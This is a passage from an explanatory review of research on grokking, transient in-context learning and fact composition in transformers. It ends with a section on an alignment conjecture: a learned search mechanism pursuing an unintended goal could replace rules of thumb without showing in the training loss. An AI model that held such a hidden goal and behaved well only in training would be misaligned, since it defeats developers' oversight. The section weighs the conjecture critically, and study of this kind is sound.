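Earlier work had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. In-context learning emerged and then disappeared, while accuracy on the stored-label test slowly rose. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the change wasn't visible in the training curve. They call this, in a sense, the opposite of grokking, because the model moves from a more general solution to a less general one. The same thing happened at every depth they tried, and when they replaced the images with word representations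 from the LLaMA language models.

With a moderate L2 penalty on the weights, in-context learning persisted throughout training and the stored labels faded instead. With a stronger penalty, in-context learning became temporary again and the stored labels never developed. Singh and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is the lower-norm solution. Weight decay on the layers thought to store facts, or on those that process the images, also helped preserve in-context learning, but weight decay on the attention layers alone did not.

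Varma and colleagues conjecture that circuit efficiency explains this result. Copying from the input works for any set of labels, so it should need no extra norm as the number of classes grows, while a network that stores labels needs more. Consistent with this, in-context learning lasted longer with 12,800 classes of 20 images than with 1,600 classes of 160, though both training sets had 256,000 images. But each class appears less often when there are more classes, which could slow down storage for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

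Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits. The runs without weight decay are harder to reconcile with this, because they moved towards what seems to be the less efficient solution. A possible reason, according to Singh and colleagues, is that attention can't focus perfectly on the matching image, so copying leaves a small loss that stored labels can remove. If so, the two strategies don't fit the training data equally well, and comparing their norms at equal logits can't determine which one the model ends up using.

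### Strategies that share parts

A follow-up by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a network small enough to analyse in detail. The network had two attention layers, and each input contained two labelled images and a third to label.

The final strategy was a hybrid. The network stored which label belongs to which class but could use this information only if the label appeared somewhere in the input. When the right label was present but attached to the wrong image, the network favored it over the other label 98.7% of the time. When the right label was absent, accuracy was 0.08%.

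Both strategies use the second layer to find a label in the input and copy it to the output, but they differ in the first layer. During in-context learning, the first layer attaches information about each image to the label that follows it, so the second layer can find the right label by matching the new image to an earlier one. Later, each label position attends mostly to itself in the first layer, and the second layer matches the new image to the label directly.

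To test this, the researchers combined layers from different points in training. Putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network hardly changed their behaviour once the initial circuits had formed. Freezing the first layer at a given point stopped any further change in strategy, so the competition took place in the first layer.

Because the two strategies shared a second layer, learning one could also make the other easier to learn. When the researchers changed the labels in every input, so that only in-context learning could work, the network got stuck for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it a second layer from a network that had finished training on the original task. Second layers from a network that had learned only the hybrid strategy also worked, but only if they came from the middle of its training.

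A small mathematical model reproduces the rise and fall. The vectors a and d represent the parts that belong only to in-context learning and the hybrid strategy, respectively, while b and c represent the shared parts. The loss is

L = (M₁ + μ) M₂ + α ‖a‖² ‖d‖²

M₁ = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖²

M₂ = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖²

Stars mark the target values, and ⊗ forms all products of the vectors' entries. In the simulation, d has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20 each, which makes the hybrid strategy slower to learn. If μ is 0, perfect in-context learning (M₁ = 0) makes the first term zero, and the model keeps the faster strategy. The simulation uses μ = 0.1, so the first term is still a tenth of M₂ and training continues to increase d. The last term penalises having both a and d, so a shrinks back to zero as d grows.

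This model contains no ordinary weight decay. One strategy replaces the other because it can remove a remaining error and the two can't fully coexist. The model also implies that in-context learning would persist if it were no longer at a disadvantage in fitting the data. When the researchers made the matching example identical to the image in question, in-context learning persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in the 12-layer one.

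Efficiency may still be the reason an L2 penalty preserves in-context learning, but these results show that a network can also change strategy for other reasons. The results also conflict with a simplifying assumption in Varma and colleagues' theorem, that each circuit has its own weights. If circuits share a layer, strengthening one can help the other form.

### Combining stored facts

Wang and colleagues trained a transformer to combine stored facts, for instance to infer the birth year of Ann's spouse, Bob. With 2,000 entities and 7.2 training conclusions per basic fact, the network fitted its training set after about 14,000 steps. Accuracy on unseen conclusions never exceeded 9.2% up to that point, and became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps.

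To trace how the two-step circuit formed, they matched internal states to the most similar entities and swapped single states between inputs to see which ones changed the answer. Bob, the result of the first look-up, was already recognisable in the middle of the network when the delay began, but the state representing him had little influence on the answer. That influence grew as the network grokked, which suggests that the second look-up, in the upper layers, was forming during the delay.

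Wang and colleagues argue that the two-step circuit wins because it stores fewer facts. If so, stronger weight decay should speed up grokking, and it did. Their evidence for efficiency is indirect, because they counted stored facts and did not measure each circuit's norm.

The same argument explains where the network fails. Wang and colleagues set aside 5% of the facts, which the network learned individually but which no conclusion in the training data used. After 2 million steps, the network still could not combine them. The second look-up needs its own copy of a fact in the upper layers, and training does not push the network to store copies that no training conclusion uses.

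The result was different on a comparison task, in which the network learned the values of 20 attributes for 1,000 entities and had to identify, for example, which of two people was older. It again generalised late to new conclusions, but this time it also succeeded with reserved facts, which training had never combined. Its circuit looked up both values in parallel in the lower layers and compared them in higher layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact.

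*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers that reuse the same weights in successive layers, which lets the second look-up use facts stored for the first. These networks did learn to combine reserved facts, but their accuracy on those facts settled only after a million steps, whereas they fitted the training data after about 100,000.

He and colleagues then added training conclusions that paired each reserved fact with an ordinary one, with the reserved fact in either position. Within 300,000 steps, whenever the network combined two reserved facts correctly, it had first identified the intermediate entity (Bob, in the example). The network that took a million steps used the same path. They conclude that the path forms early for ordinary facts, and that the long delay is the time needed to connect the reserved facts to it.

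Their choice of data may explain why the path formed so early. They used 18 conclusions per fact. At that ratio, Wang and colleagues' network generalised to unseen combinations of ordinary facts before it had finished fitting its training set. The memorising circuit therefore probably never got far ahead of the generalising one. At a lower ratio, the path for ordinary facts might also form late.

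In another experiment, the added conclusions used the reserved facts only in the second position. Test accuracy again rose late, but the network did not reach its answers through the intermediate entity. He and colleagues call this "fake grokking". A late rise to high test accuracy therefore isn't enough to identify the circuit that produced it.

The difference mattered when the networks were taught 2,000 new facts. A network with the intended circuit could use a new fact in the first step and immediately complete the second. When the new fact belonged in the second step, the network identified the right intermediate entity but failed to give the answer. The fake-grokked network memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones at all. Even the intended circuit was therefore less general than its test accuracy suggested, at least in this type of transformer.

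### Looking for grokking in language-model training

A language model sees most of its training text only about once, and it learns to predict the next word rather than to solve the tasks researchers later test it on. It has no small training set to fit perfectly while its performance on a matching test set lags behind. Studies of grokking in pretraining, the main stage of training on general text, have to find substitutes for both the training set and the test set.

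In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which each input passes through only some of the components. They counted a piece of training text as memorised once its loss had become low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they trained each version further to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code, common-sense questions and specialist knowledge.

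Benchmark scores began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised a good deal of text, and mathematics and code required more memorisation than the other two areas. Li and colleagues matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions and found a delay within each pair, which they call local grokking. The whole model did not grok at a single moment. After the training loss on a group had levelled off, the model also came to use more similar sequences of experts for different texts, as we might expect if it were replacing separate solutions with shared ones.

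However, ordinary uneven learning could produce much of this pattern. A model may learn to predict a text about algebra before it can solve an algebra problem, because solving the problem is harder. The curves also look sharper because Li and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by the training step from which the model consistently answered them correctly, so each group's accuracy must rise around that step. They also concentrated on texts that the model memorised early, which leaves more time for a delay to appear.

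Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) raise two other objections in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. The extra instruction training makes it unclear whether the changes come from pretraining alone, and the study defines grokking by training loss without a held-out set of comparable examples. Their own experiment comes closer to the usual comparison between training and test data.

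They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on text from the web for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens. Every 100 steps, they tested whether the model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an almost identical ungrammatical one. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. For each pair of sentences, they extracted the short phrase containing the error and the words needed to detect it. If either version of the phrase appeared word for word in the training text, they counted the pair as exposed.

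For five types of grammatical rule, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs before unexposed ones. The smaller and larger models generally showed the same order. The researchers also divided the pairs at random 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same. For each of the five rules, in at least two of three training runs, the random divisions rarely produced a delay as long as the one between exposed and unexposed pairs. A sixth rule met their initial criteria but showed no delay, and they left it out of the main analysis.

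This is better evidence that exposure is linked to earlier success, but it doesn't show that the model memorised the phrases first. Phrases that appear in the training text tend to contain more common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words sooner. Random divisions don't control for this. A phrase also counted as exposed if it appeared at any time in the 2,000 steps, possibly after the model had begun to choose the right sentence.

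Both studies also looked inside the models. In Muckatira and colleagues' models, attention from the word that decides grammaticality to the word it depends on was concentrated in a few heads, which could be part of a general circuit for grammar. But neither study identifies a memorising circuit that it replaces, or compares how much parameter norm the two circuits would need. The measured delays therefore don't yet show competition between circuits.

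A better test would start with two mechanisms for the same ability in one language model, like those Singh and colleagues found in their small network. Researchers could then follow both through pretraining, compare the norms each needs to produce equally large logits, and repeat the run with different strengths of weight decay. If efficiency decides the competition, weight decay should change how fast one mechanism replaces the other.

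### A conjecture about goals

Some discussions of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, apply the idea of competing circuits to mesa-optimisers. These are learned mechanisms that search for actions that serve some goal. A network might first learn many separate rules of thumb while a general search mechanism forms slowly beside them. If the search mechanism needed less parameter norm than the rules, training could strengthen it and weaken them. The search mechanism might pursue a different goal from the intended one and still behave well on all the training data, so the change would not show in the training loss.

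The experiments on in-context learning are a precedent for part of this. Networks changed strategy while their training loss kept falling, and only special tests revealed the change. But those networks labelled images, and neither strategy involved goals. Efficiency is also no reason to expect a bad goal, because weight decay would not favour either of two search mechanisms that behaved identically in training and needed the same norm.

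One reply to the conjecture is that grokking experiments differ too much from language-model training to supply a mechanism for such a takeover. They may instead suggest more broadly that simple general solutions often exist but need many parts of a network to work together, and that regularisation favours them once there is enough data. Natural data also allows many intermediate solutions, so rules of thumb might merge into more general ones gradually, without a separate mechanism suddenly displacing them. The conjecture requires a search mechanism that forms late, needs less weight norm than the rules it replaces and has a different goal, and the experiments described here don't demonstrate one.
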